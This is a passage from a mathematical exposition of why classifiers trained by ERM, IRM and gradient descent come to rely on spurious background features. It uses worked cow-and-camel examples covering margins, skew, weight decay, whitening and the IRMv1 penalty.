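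Any classifier with a non-zero spurious weight will make a wrong prediction if that spurious feature moves far enough in the harmful direction. In an environment where only this point occurs, the error is $1 - q$. The solution sets of ERM and IRM always include such classifiers, so neither method can guarantee success. Wildlife-camera pictures are a realistic case because each camera has a fixed background, apart from changes in light and vegetation, so a new location brings backgrounds that never occurred in training.

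The table shows the score of a cow in the four-point example, where $x_{\text{spu}}$ takes only the values $+1$ (grass) and $-1$ (sand) in training.

| Weights | $x_{\text{spu}} = 1$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $-2$ | $-6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $(1, 0.2)$ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $-0.2$ |
| $(1, 0.8)$ | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | $-0.6$ | $-3.8$ |

All three classifiers label the four training pictures correctly, but the one with weights $(1, 0.8)$ labels a cow at $x_{\text{spu}} = -2$ "camel". By symmetry, it labels a camel at $x_{\text{spu}} = 2$ "cow", so it is always wrong in a test environment with only these two kinds of picture. A classifier with a smaller spurious weight still fails, but at more extreme values of $x_{\text{spu}}$. The prediction for a cow changes at $x_{\text{spu}} = -1.25$ for weights $(1, 0.8)$ and at $-5$ for $(1, 0.2)$.

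The value 0, which could stand for ground that is half grass and half sand, is also absent from training, so it violates support overlap. But every classifier that is correct on all four training pictures is also correct at 0, because its score there lies between its scores for grass and sand. The theorem's second part therefore doesn't apply to every new value. Its proof relies on being able to move the spurious features as far as necessary.

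### New frequencies and missing combinations

If a classifier labels all four pictures correctly, changing $p$ alone causes no errors but can raise the logistic loss. With weights $(1, 0.8)$ the loss rises from 0.20 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.55 at $p = 0.1$, because the score for a cow on sand is only 0.2. With weights $(1, 0)$ it is 0.31 at every $p$. Ignoring the background therefore gives a lower loss at $p = 0.1$, even though the accuracy is the same.

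If $p = 1$ in every training environment, cows on sand and camels on grass never occur, and zero training error requires only $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} > 0$. Half of all directions satisfy this, compared with a quarter when all four pictures occur. They include $(0, 1)$, which uses only the background, and even $(-0.5, 1)$, which treats the shape of a cow as evidence for a camel. Both classifiers mislabel every cow on sand. Each feature still takes both of its values in training, so support overlap holds for each feature separately, but not for their combinations. A single training environment with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 would be enough to restore overlap for the combinations.

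With a finite training set, a value of $p$ close to 1 causes similar trouble. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure this with a ratio of probabilities. For a training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, a test distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ and a tolerated test error $\epsilon$, they define

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\, \mathcal{D}'(E) \ge \epsilon} \frac{\mathcal{D}(E)}{\mathcal{D}'(E)},$$

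where $E$ ranges over all events with a test probability of at least $\epsilon$. The number of training examples that guarantees a test error below $\epsilon$, for any classifier that fits the training data, grows roughly in proportion to $1/(\epsilon\rho)$. If $p$ is 0.99 in training and 0.01 at test, pictures where background and label disagree make up 1% of the training data and 99% of the test data, so $\rho = 1/99$. The guarantee then requires about a hundred times as many examples as it would without any shift. At $p = 1$ the ratio is zero, and no number of examples is enough for the guarantee.

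Aaronson and colleagues also show that training and test data can differ completely on features that neither the true rule nor the learned rule uses. Matching only on the features that the true rule uses is not enough. Suppose the true rule for telling cats from dogs uses only the animal, but the top-left pixel is red in every training picture. A classifier that gives the right answer when this pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow fits the training data perfectly. If the pixel is yellow in every test picture, the classifier gets them all wrong.

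They therefore favour rules that depend on few features. In the four-point example with $p$ between 0 and 1, the only direction that uses a single feature and fits the training data is $(1, 0)$. Counting features this way requires shape and background as separate inputs. If $S$ has mixed them, we can only count the directions in the input space that a classifier uses, and $(1, 0.8)$ uses one direction, just as $(1, 0)$ does. Aaronson and colleagues extend their guarantee to such directions, but the training and test data must then match on the space spanned by the true and learned directions. Here that space is the whole plane, so the guarantee does not cover new backgrounds.

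### A weaker condition on the invariant features

Ahuja and colleagues call support overlap of the invariant features necessary, whereas Deng and Jia argue that it is "not necessarily needed". They replace it with a condition on classifiers. Let $F(P)$ be the set of linear classifiers on the invariant features that have the lowest 0-1 error under a distribution $P$, and let $P^{tr}$ be the average of the training distributions. The condition is

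$$F(P^{tr}) \subseteq F(P^e) \quad \text{for every test environment } e.$$

Every classifier on the invariant features that is optimal in training must also be optimal in each test environment. If the hyperplane strictly separates the training data, support overlap implies this condition, because all classifiers that are optimal in training assign the same labels to the invariant feature values that occur there.

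The converse is false, as the example with two invariant features shows. A rule $(a, b)$ labels the training cows and camels correctly when $2a + b > 0$ and $a + 2b > 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $3a + 3b > 0$, so every rule that fits the training data also correctly labels a cow at $(3, 3)$, a point that never occurred in training. The same is true of any new cow between the rays from the origin through $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, however far out it lies.

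This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the set of all environments that fit the model. That set includes an environment where every animal is at $(-1, 1)$. If $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the true rule, then $(0.8, 0.6)$ is optimal in training but has an error of $1 - q$ in that environment, so Deng and Jia's condition excludes that environment. Whenever the theorem's assumptions hold, some tilted hyperplane fits the training data but fails in another environment, so their condition rules out part of the full set. Deng and Jia state the theorem for tests on all possible environments, and they define success relative to a chosen set of test environments. Support overlap is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a guarantee on a restricted set, and a guarantee for the full set remains impossible.

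The new condition is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. The labelling rule has an error of $q$ everywhere, so the condition amounts to requiring that every classifier on the invariant features that is optimal in training also has an error of $q$ at test. Checking this requires no test labels, because the condition holds if all these classifiers agree on the test inputs. But it does require knowing the invariant features, which the learner does not observe.

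The condition also places no limit on classifiers that use the background, such as the one with weights $(1, 0.8)$. Deng and Jia use their condition only in the last step of a proof, after their method has removed the spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues rely on an entropy penalty to remove those features.

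## How margin decides which feature ERM uses

When many classifiers fit the training data, the training algorithm determines which one results. Gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss, if run for long enough, selects the linear classifier with the largest margin. A feature with large values makes a large margin easy to reach. The classifier can therefore rely more on the background than on the animal's shape, even though the shape alone separates the classes perfectly.

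### Gradient descent and the largest margin

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. On separable data, the weights grow without limit under the logistic and exponential losses, but their direction settles, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. After $t$ steps the weights are

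$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + r(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a score $y\,(w \cdot x)$ of at least 1. The remainder $r(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. Finding the shortest such vector is the same as finding the largest margin, which equals $1/\|\hat{w}\|$. Nothing in the loss asks for a large margin. The preference comes from the algorithm, so researchers call it the implicit bias of gradient descent.

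Gradient descent favours a large margin because a point with score $s$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$. If one cow scores 10 and another scores 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Late in training, the points with the lowest scores therefore determine nearly every step, and each step raises those scores. The direction of the weight vector stops changing once the lowest score can't rise any further relative to the vector's length.

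The loss falls like $1/t$ in the number of steps $t$, but the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

### A background that always agrees with the label

Suppose every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Let $x_{\text{inv}} = a\,y$ and $x_{\text{spu}} = b\,y$, where the positive numbers $a$ and $b$ are the margins of the two features. Every training picture then has the same value of $ys$, namely $a\,w_{\text{inv}} + b\,w_{\text{spu}}$. The shortest weight vector that makes this equal to 1 is parallel to $(a, b)$:

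$$(w_{\text{inv}}, w_{\text{spu}}) = \frac{(a, b)}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

Gradient descent from zero weights has this direction from its first step, because every picture pushes the weights along $(a, b)$. The shape contributes $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ to the score of a cow on grass, and the background contributes $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$. If the test picture shows a cow on sand, the background's contribution changes sign and the score becomes

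$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Weights | Cow on grass | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $(0.4, 0.2)$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $(0.4, 0.8)$ | 1 | $-0.6$ |
| 0.01 | 1 | $(0.01, 1.00)$ | 1 | $-0.9998$ |

The shape predicts the label perfectly in every row, and only its scale differs. Whenever $b$ exceeds $a$, the classifier mislabels every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

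### A background that agrees 95% of the time

A few exceptions in the training data change the max-margin solution completely. With both kinds of background present, the classifier needs $a\,w_{\text{inv}} + b\,w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1$ and $a\,w_{\text{inv}} - b\,w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1$. The shortest solution, $(1/a, 0)$, ignores the background. For $a = 0.01$ it is $(100, 0)$. But training may take a very long time to get near it, as we can calculate for the exponential loss with $p = 0.95$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$.

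The calculation uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and all weights start at zero. Let $u = a\,w_{\text{inv}}$ be the shape's contribution to a cow's score, and let $v = b\,w_{\text{spu}}$ be the contribution of grass. The majority pictures, where the background agrees with the label, have $ys = u + v$. The minority pictures have $ys = u - v$. The contributions change at the rates

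$$\frac{du}{dt} = a^2 e^{-u}\big[p\,e^{-v} + (1-p)\,e^{v}\big], \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = b^2 e^{-u}\big[p\,e^{-v} - (1-p)\,e^{v}\big].$$

The factor $a^2$ is 10,000 times smaller than $b^2$, so the background's contribution moves first. It stops growing when the second bracket is zero, at

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 19 = 1.47.$$

The spurious weight reaches 1.46 after 10 units of time and 1.47 after 20, when the invariant weight is only 0.09. The minority pictures have $ys$ close to $-1.47$, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

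From this point the spurious weight stays at 1.47, and the first bracket stays at $2\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.436$. Solving the equation for $u$ then gives $e^u = 1 + 0.436\,a^2 t$. The minority pictures become correct when $u$ exceeds 1.47, which requires an invariant weight above 147. Since $e^{1.47}$ is $\sqrt{19} = 4.359$, this happens at

$$t = \frac{4.359 - 1}{0.436 \times 0.0001} \approx 77{,}000.$$

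At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 770,000 steps. Until then the classifier makes the same predictions as one that uses only the background. Its error is 5% in training and 90% in an environment where $p = 0.1$. When it first classifies the minority pictures correctly, the spurious weight is 1% of the invariant weight, so comparing the weights alone can be misleading if the features have different scales.

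The delay is proportional to $1/a^2$ when $a$ is small, and at $a = 0.1$ it is about 770 units. With $a = b = 1$ there is no delay. The minority pictures then have $ys = \ln(1 + 0.1t)$, which is positive from the start. (The formula for the delay does not apply here, because it assumes that the spurious weight settles before $u$ has grown.)

The classifier starts out wrong on the minority pictures only if the background's contribution initially grows faster than the shape's, which means $b^2(2p - 1) > a^2$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a neural network with one part for each feature. The spurious part learns faster at the start exactly when $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the majority's share of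 the data. The loss on minority examples then rises above $\log 2$, the loss of a classifier that gives both classes equal probability.

### Geometric skew

In these examples, all animals of a class have the same shape value. Nagarajan and colleagues found that when shape values vary, even the max-margin classifier can use the background, despite training examples that are exceptions to the link between background and class. They attribute this to geometric skew, which means that these few minority examples are easier to classify by their invariant features than the training set as a whole.

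Suppose $x_{\text{inv}}$ is $y$ for most animals but only $0.1y$ for the 1% that are half hidden. Let the background be $\pm 1$, and take 1,000 training pictures with $p = 0.95$. The 950 majority pictures almost certainly include a half-hidden animal. The 50 minority pictures include none with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$. In that case the classifier has to satisfy

$$0.1\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1.$$

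A classifier that ignores the background needs $w_{\text{inv}} = 10$ because of the half-hidden animals. The max-margin weights are $(1.82, 0.82)$, a vector of length 2. The background supplies most of the margin for the half-hidden animals in the majority group, and a modest invariant weight is enough for the minority group. At test time, a half-hidden cow on sand has a score of $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$, so the classifier labels it "camel".

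The example also suggests why fitting more points requires larger weights. Each new point adds a constraint, so the shortest weight vector that meets all the constraints cannot get shorter, and a larger sample contains more of the rare points near the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on handwritten digits and small photographs, but they only suspect that rare, hard examples explain it.

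Their theorem expresses the skew as a ratio. Let $w_{\min}$ be the shortest vector that gives every minority point a score $ys$ of at least 1 using only invariant features, let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest one for the whole training set, and let $\kappa = \|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$. For a spurious feature with values $\pm 1$, the informal version of the theorem gives

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

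In the half-hidden example $\kappa = 1/10$, so the bounds are 0.37 and 9, and the actual weight is 0.82. The proof gives a sharper lower bound of roughly $1 - 2\kappa$, or 0.8 here, provided the spurious feature's scale is well above the invariant margin, as it is in this example. As the minority group shrinks, $\kappa$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background then lowers a score by about 2, enough to misclassify a point whose training score was 1. When the minority is about as hard to fit as the whole set, the upper bound is more useful. At $\kappa = 0.9$, it limits the spurious weight to 0.11.

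Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea by training a linear classifier to predict obesity level from habits, using a dataset of 1,892 people. On the original data, use of public transport was almost unrelated to the label, and the max-margin classifier was right on every test case. They then selected a training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The classifier trained on this set was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the two agreed but 57.2% accurate where they disagreed.

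The spurious cue need not be visible. In another experiment they trained an image network on photographs of cats and dogs, about 20 tinted green and the rest blue. The tint was independent of the label, yet accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when all test pictures were green. They attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a copy of the picture that predicts the label in blue pictures but has the opposite sign in green ones.

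### Statistical skew

The other failure mode that Nagarajan and colleagues describe occurs when the max-margin classifier ignores the background but training stops before reaching it. They call it statistical skew, because it depends on how often each kind of picture occurs. The delay of 77,000 units is an extreme case, made worse by the difference in scale. In the four-point example with $a = b = 1$, they solved gradient flow under the exponential loss exactly:

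$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

These equations give the following values of $w_{\text{spu}}/w_{\text{inv}}$:

| Time $t$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

At the first step, all pictures have the same loss, and the spurious weight increases by an amount proportional to $2p - 1$. It then rises towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and never decreases. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls only because the invariant weight keeps growing logarithmically. The classifier never mislabels a training picture, but at a ratio of 0.11 it mislabels a cow if $x_{\text{spu}}$ is below about $-9$.

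A general theorem shows that when the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, the background's contribution to the score, divided by that of the invariant features, shrinks like $1/\ln t$. The upper bound on this ratio is proportional to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 1.10 at $p = 0.75$ and 2.94 at $p = 0.95$.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data without geometric skew. They made two copies of each of 30,000 images of handwritten digits, one with a spurious signal that agreed with the label and one with a signal that disagreed. This gave a balanced set of 60,000 images. For the skewed set, they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones 10 to 1, giving 330,000 images. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. Yet the network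 trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy than the one trained on the balanced set when the signal's strength changed or its link to the label reversed.

A version with colour photographs gave the same result, but even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust. Neither kind of skew explains this, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect a cause specific to how networks learn.

A spurious weight can persist in other geometries too. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) considers data in which the points nearest the boundary do not span the input space. After 20,000 steps, the remaining spurious weight was larger than with a control dataset whose nearest points did span it. Reversing a spurious feature of size 1 reduces the margin by twice the remaining weight.

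### Remembering the exceptions

In the four-point example, enough training makes the background's share of the score negligible. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that this may not happen when the input also contains irrelevant noise. In their example, the invariant feature equals the label, the spurious feature is $\pm 10$, and the other 298 features are random numbers. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and tested it on data in which they agreed 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was about $10^{-9}$, but test accuracy was below 40%.

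The classifier uses the spurious feature to label the majority and memorises the noise of the minority examples, which are exceptions to that rule. With hundreds of noise features, each example has a nearly unique noise pattern. Adding the minority examples' patterns to the weights raises each of their scores by an amount proportional to the number of features $d$, while the effect on other examples is random and grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. The classifier can therefore correct the minority examples with little effect on the majority. The correction doesn't help on test examples because their noise is different, and accuracy on minority test examples was about 30%.

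Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the invariant one when exceptions make up less than 10% of the data and both $d$ and the spurious feature's scale are large enough. Unlike the theorem of Wald and colleagues, this result does not require more features than training examples. It also applies when the spurious feature adds no information about the label. Maximising the margin therefore causes the failure, since a classifier that used only the invariant feature would make no errors in any environment.

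### Is controlling the margin enough?

Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all training scores towards the same value instead of rewarding ever larger ones. They prove that a linear classifier uses only the invariant feature if it gives every training example in their model exactly the same $ys$ and there are fewer features than examples. The squared loss has the same effect in the four-point example.

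Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are not the only cause of the problem. They model the data as clusters, where cluster $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has its centre at $\mu_k$. If the centres are at right angles to each other and all clusters have variance $\sigma^2$, training with the squared loss gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

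$$\frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

Suppose that two majority clusters hold 45% of the data each, two minority clusters hold 5% each, and all centres are at distance 1. With no variance within the clusters, every direction has a weight of 1. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 for the majority's direction and 0.83 for the minority's, and with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ they fall to 0.47 and 0.09. Variation within the clusters makes the classifier favour the majority's direction even though the squared loss does not reward large margins. Lim and colleagues also proved that strongly penalising the size of the scores, which is one way to control the margin, leads to the same boundary as the squared loss.

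The two results are compatible. A linear classifier can give exactly equal scores only if the invariant feature has the same size in every example of a class. In the earlier example with two sizes of shape value, the squared loss also gave weight to the background. Controlling the margin therefore helps most when the invariant feature varies little.

### Weight decay, scaling and the optimiser

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, to correct statistical skew, because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, proved that in the four-point example with features of equal scale ($a = b = 1$) and $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the weights that minimise the logistic loss plus this penalty satisfy $0 < w_{\text{spu}} < w_{\text{inv}}$ for every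 $\lambda > 0$. The classifier therefore makes no errors in any environment with the same four pictures.

With unequal scales, weight decay can make the failure permanent. When $a = 0.01$, classifying the minority pictures correctly requires an invariant weight of about 147, which the penalty discourages. For $p = 0.95$, $b = 1$ and the exponential loss, the best weights classify the minority pictures correctly only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.000007. Lim and colleagues trained an image network with a weight decay of 0.0001, which in this example would leave every minority picture misclassified however long training ran.

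Removing the difference in scale works better. Whitening replaces the features with combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the four-point example, it makes the majority and minority scores grow at the same rate, and under the exponential loss both equal $\ln(1+t)$. The classifier then does not use the background from the first step onwards, for any $a$ and $b$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. This works even if the input mixes the two features, but not at $p = 1$, where the features are perfectly correlated and whitening cannot separate them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a benefit for linear classifiers trained on the internal features of networks.

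The weights also depend on the optimiser. Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent, adjusts each weight's step to the typical size of its gradient. For linear classifiers on separable data, it tends to the solution whose largest single weight is as small as possible, as Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Rich and the Simple*. If the background always agrees with the label, both weights are then $1/(a+b)$, and the score of a cow on sand is $(a-b)/(a+b)$. For $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$ this is $-0.98$ instead of $-0.9998$, so the classifier still fails.

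When the data contain exceptions, Adam can learn the invariant feature sooner than gradient descent. In its simplest form, without averaging over past steps, Adam moves every weight by the same amount at each step. The invariant weight in the 95% example then reaches 147 after 147 units of time, compared with 77,000 for gradient descent. How many steps this saves depends on the learning rates, and people usually set a much lower one for Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues used 0.0001 for Adam and 0.1 for gradient descent in one illustration. At those rates, Adam would take about 1.5 million steps here and gradient descent 770,000. In their experiments on six datasets with spurious correlations, Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples.

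### When the shortcut is simpler

ERM can also favour a spurious feature because it is simpler, even if its scale is the same. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network whose inputs are all $\pm 1$. The label depends on whether two of the inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label with probability $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the share of exceptions.

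The network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially from early in training. Its response to the true rule also grows, but from a much smaller start, and it almost stops growing once the majority examples have large scores, because their gradients become tiny. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions are rare enough ($\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs), the network still relies on the shortcut after enough training to have learned the rule had the shortcut been absent. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions.

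With a fixed share of exceptions the outcome can be better. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough $\lambda$, the network eventually learned the true rule, although some neurons kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation for one neuron shows how strongly the delay depends on $\lambda$. The shortcut's contribution to the score levels off at $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, and the response to the true rule then grows exponentially at the rate

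$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

If that response starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time when 5% of examples are exceptions, and after about 400 units when 0.1% are exceptions.

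## Why the IRM penalty does not remove the preference for large margins

On separable data, the penalty that IRMv1 adds to the loss does not counteract the preference for large margins. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the scores grow, whichever features produce them, and in the limit it favours the same max-margin classifier as the logistic loss alone.

### The penalty on separable data

Suppose a classifier gives every training picture the same value $m$ of $ys$. If we multiply its scores by $w$, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-wm})$, and the derivative at $w = 1$ is $-m/(1+e^m)$. The penalty in each environment is therefore

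$$\left(\frac{m}{1+e^m}\right)^2.$$

Under the squared loss, the same calculation gives $m^2(m-1)^2$.

| $m$ | Penalty, logistic loss | Penalty, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 8,100 |

The logistic penalty peaks at 0.078, near $m = 1.28$, and then falls almost exponentially. Arjovsky and colleagues derived their penalty from linear least squares, where this does not happen. They rejected a more obvious measure, the distance between the classifier in use and the best classifier for each environment, because in their example it jumps at the invariant solution and tends to zero as the representation moves far away from it. Their gradient penalty has neither problem under the squared loss, but under the logistic loss it also tends to zero far from the solution.

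The formula contains only $m$, so the penalty is the same whether the margin comes from the animal's shape or from the background. Suppose again that every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, with $x_{\text{inv}} = a\,y$ and $x_{\text{spu}} = b\,y$. Then $m = a\,w_{\text{inv}} + b\,w_{\text{spu}}$ in every environment. Both the loss and the penalty depend on the weights only through this sum, so the gradient of the IRMv1 objective points along $(a, b)$ for every $\lambda$. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent therefore produces weights that point in the same direction as those from ERM. If $b$ exceeds $a$, the classifier mislabels every cow on sand, however strong the penalty is.

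A strong penalty can still stop training near the zero classifier, because for $\lambda$ above about 3.8 the objective in this example has a local minimum there. At $\lambda = 100$, gradient descent with small steps stops when $m$ is about 0.01. The scores are then tiny, but the background contributes as large a share of them as before.

When the scores differ between pictures, the penalty favours the classifier whose lowest score is highest. Wald and colleagues proved this in an appendix for linear classifiers on separable data, using the logistic loss or another loss with an exponential tail. They add a weight-decay term to the IRMv1 objective, find the weights that minimise the total, and let the weight decay shrink to zero. Any direction the weights approach is then a max-margin direction for the pooled data. Earlier papers noted that the penalty does not distinguish between zero-loss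 solutions, but did not determine which one it leads to.

If a classifier labels every training example correctly, each example with score $m_i$ contributes $-m_i/(1+e^{m_i})$ to the derivative. These contributions can't cancel because they are all negative, so the penalty is small only if each of them is small. When the weight vector is long, the lowest score dominates the sum and the loss. Of two separating classifiers with equally long weight vectors, the one with the larger margin therefore has both the lower loss and the lower penalty once the vectors are long enough.

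The penalty can even be higher for a classifier that ignores the background. In the earlier example with half-hidden animals, whose shape value is a tenth of the usual size, the max-margin direction was $(1.82, 0.82)$. Multiplying it by 10 gives weights $(18.2, 8.2)$, which have almost the same length as $(20, 0)$, the weights of a classifier that ignores the background. The lowest score is 10 for the classifier that uses the background and 2 for the one that ignores it. If 5% of an environment's pictures are exceptions, the penalties are about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ and $6 \times 10^{-6}$, respectively.

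The preference for large margins is harmless in the four-point example because the max-margin direction is $(1, 0)$. Wald and colleagues' proof covers the best weights for each level of weight decay, but not the path of gradient descent. The usual methods for analysing that path don't apply because the IRMv1 penalty is non-convex. In their simulations, however, IRMv1 without weight decay came very close to the max-margin classifier.

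### When the penalty detects the background

A classifier that uses only the background does incur a penalty if the background has exceptions and their frequency differs between environments. The pictures it mislabels contribute to the derivative with the opposite sign from those it labels correctly, and the two contributions cancel only at the best score for that environment. If $p$ is 0.95 in one environment and 0.99 in the other, the pooled data have $p = 0.97$, which gives a best score of $s = \log(0.97/0.03) = 3.48$. The earlier formula $s\,(\rho(s) - p)$ then gives derivatives of $0.070$ and $-0.070$, and the penalty is 0.0097.

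As before, a background-only classifier avoids the penalty only if all its scores are zero. Its logistic loss over the two environments is then 1.39, compared with 0.27 at $s = 3.48$, so the zero classifier is better only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 120. A classifier that separates the data with large scores has almost no loss and almost no penalty, so exact optimisation would select it over both. Training may not reach it, however, if the shape has a small scale. For $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, a gradient step on the penalty from the background-only classifier reduces the background weight by nearly 90 times as much as it increases the shape weight, because the penalty acts through the same weights as the loss and the difference in scale affects both.

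A theory published in August 2026 describes how such a penalty acts as its strength increases. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, borrow a method from the physics of phase transitions, where Lev Landau described the onset of magnetism by expanding the energy around the unmagnetised state. They expand the training objective around the point where the model does not use a feature. In their simplest model, the prediction is $w\theta x$, a product of two trained weights and one feature. With $\beta = w\theta$, the squared loss gives an average IRMv1 penalty over environments of exactly

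$$\overline{\beta^2 (q_e \beta - c_e)^2}, \qquad c_e = \mathbb{E}^e[xy], \quad q_e = \mathbb{E}^e[x^2].$$

Near zero, $\beta^2$ is of fourth order in the weights because $\beta$ is a product of weights. The terms for weight decay and the feature's average correlation with the label are of second order, so they alone determine whether the model starts to use the feature. If the weight decay is $\delta$, it does so whenever the average of $c_e$ exceeds $\delta$ in absolute value, whatever the value of $\lambda$. IRMv1 can therefore reduce the weight on a shortcut but can't prevent the model from starting to learn it.

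Suppose the background from the last example is the only feature and the weight decay is 0.1. With values $\pm 1$, the background has $q_e = 1$ and $c_e = 2p - 1$, which is 0.90 in one environment and 0.98 in the other.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ reached from the ERM solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

The IRMv1 penalty increases reliance on the background here. Weight decay keeps $\beta$ below the value that best fits the environments, and the penalty raises it again because the penalty is small near $\beta = 0.94$ as well as at $\beta = 0$. When $\lambda$ exceeds about 250, the objective is lowest close to $\beta = 0$, but the old solution is still a local minimum, so training that starts there may stay there.

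This matches the general prediction of Wang and colleagues that IRM's performance can change non-monotonically and then drop sharply as the penalty grows. They observed non-monotonic behaviour in the product model and in small neural networks, using data with stable, shortcut and noise features. Accuracy on shifted data improved only when the penalty reduced the model's use of the shortcut without also removing the stable features. The penalty harmed stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because in small samples stable features also appear to vary between environments.

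Some other penalties do have a second-order term. One makes the average value of a feature agree across environments. If $S$ measures how much this average varies, the model learns a feature with average correlation $c$ only if

$$c^2 > \delta\,(\delta + \lambda S).$$

With $c = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $S = 1$, a penalty strength above 1.05 removes the feature completely. But the penalty would not help with the background in the four-point example. Half of the pictures there show grass whatever $p$ is, so the average is the same in every environment and $S = 0$.

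### When a model fits its training data perfectly

As noted earlier, Wald and colleagues proved that, in a high-dimensional model, any rule that separates the training data relies on the spurious signal, whatever penalty it uses. In that model, an input of class $y$ in an environment with parameter $\theta$ has the distribution

$$x \mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\; \sigma^2 I).$$

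The vectors $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the core and spurious signals, at right angles to each other, and $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The training environments differ only in $\theta$ and in their numbers of examples, $N_1$ and $N_2$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ has the error

$$Q\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu_c + \theta\, w \cdot \mu_s}{\sigma \|w\|}\right),$$

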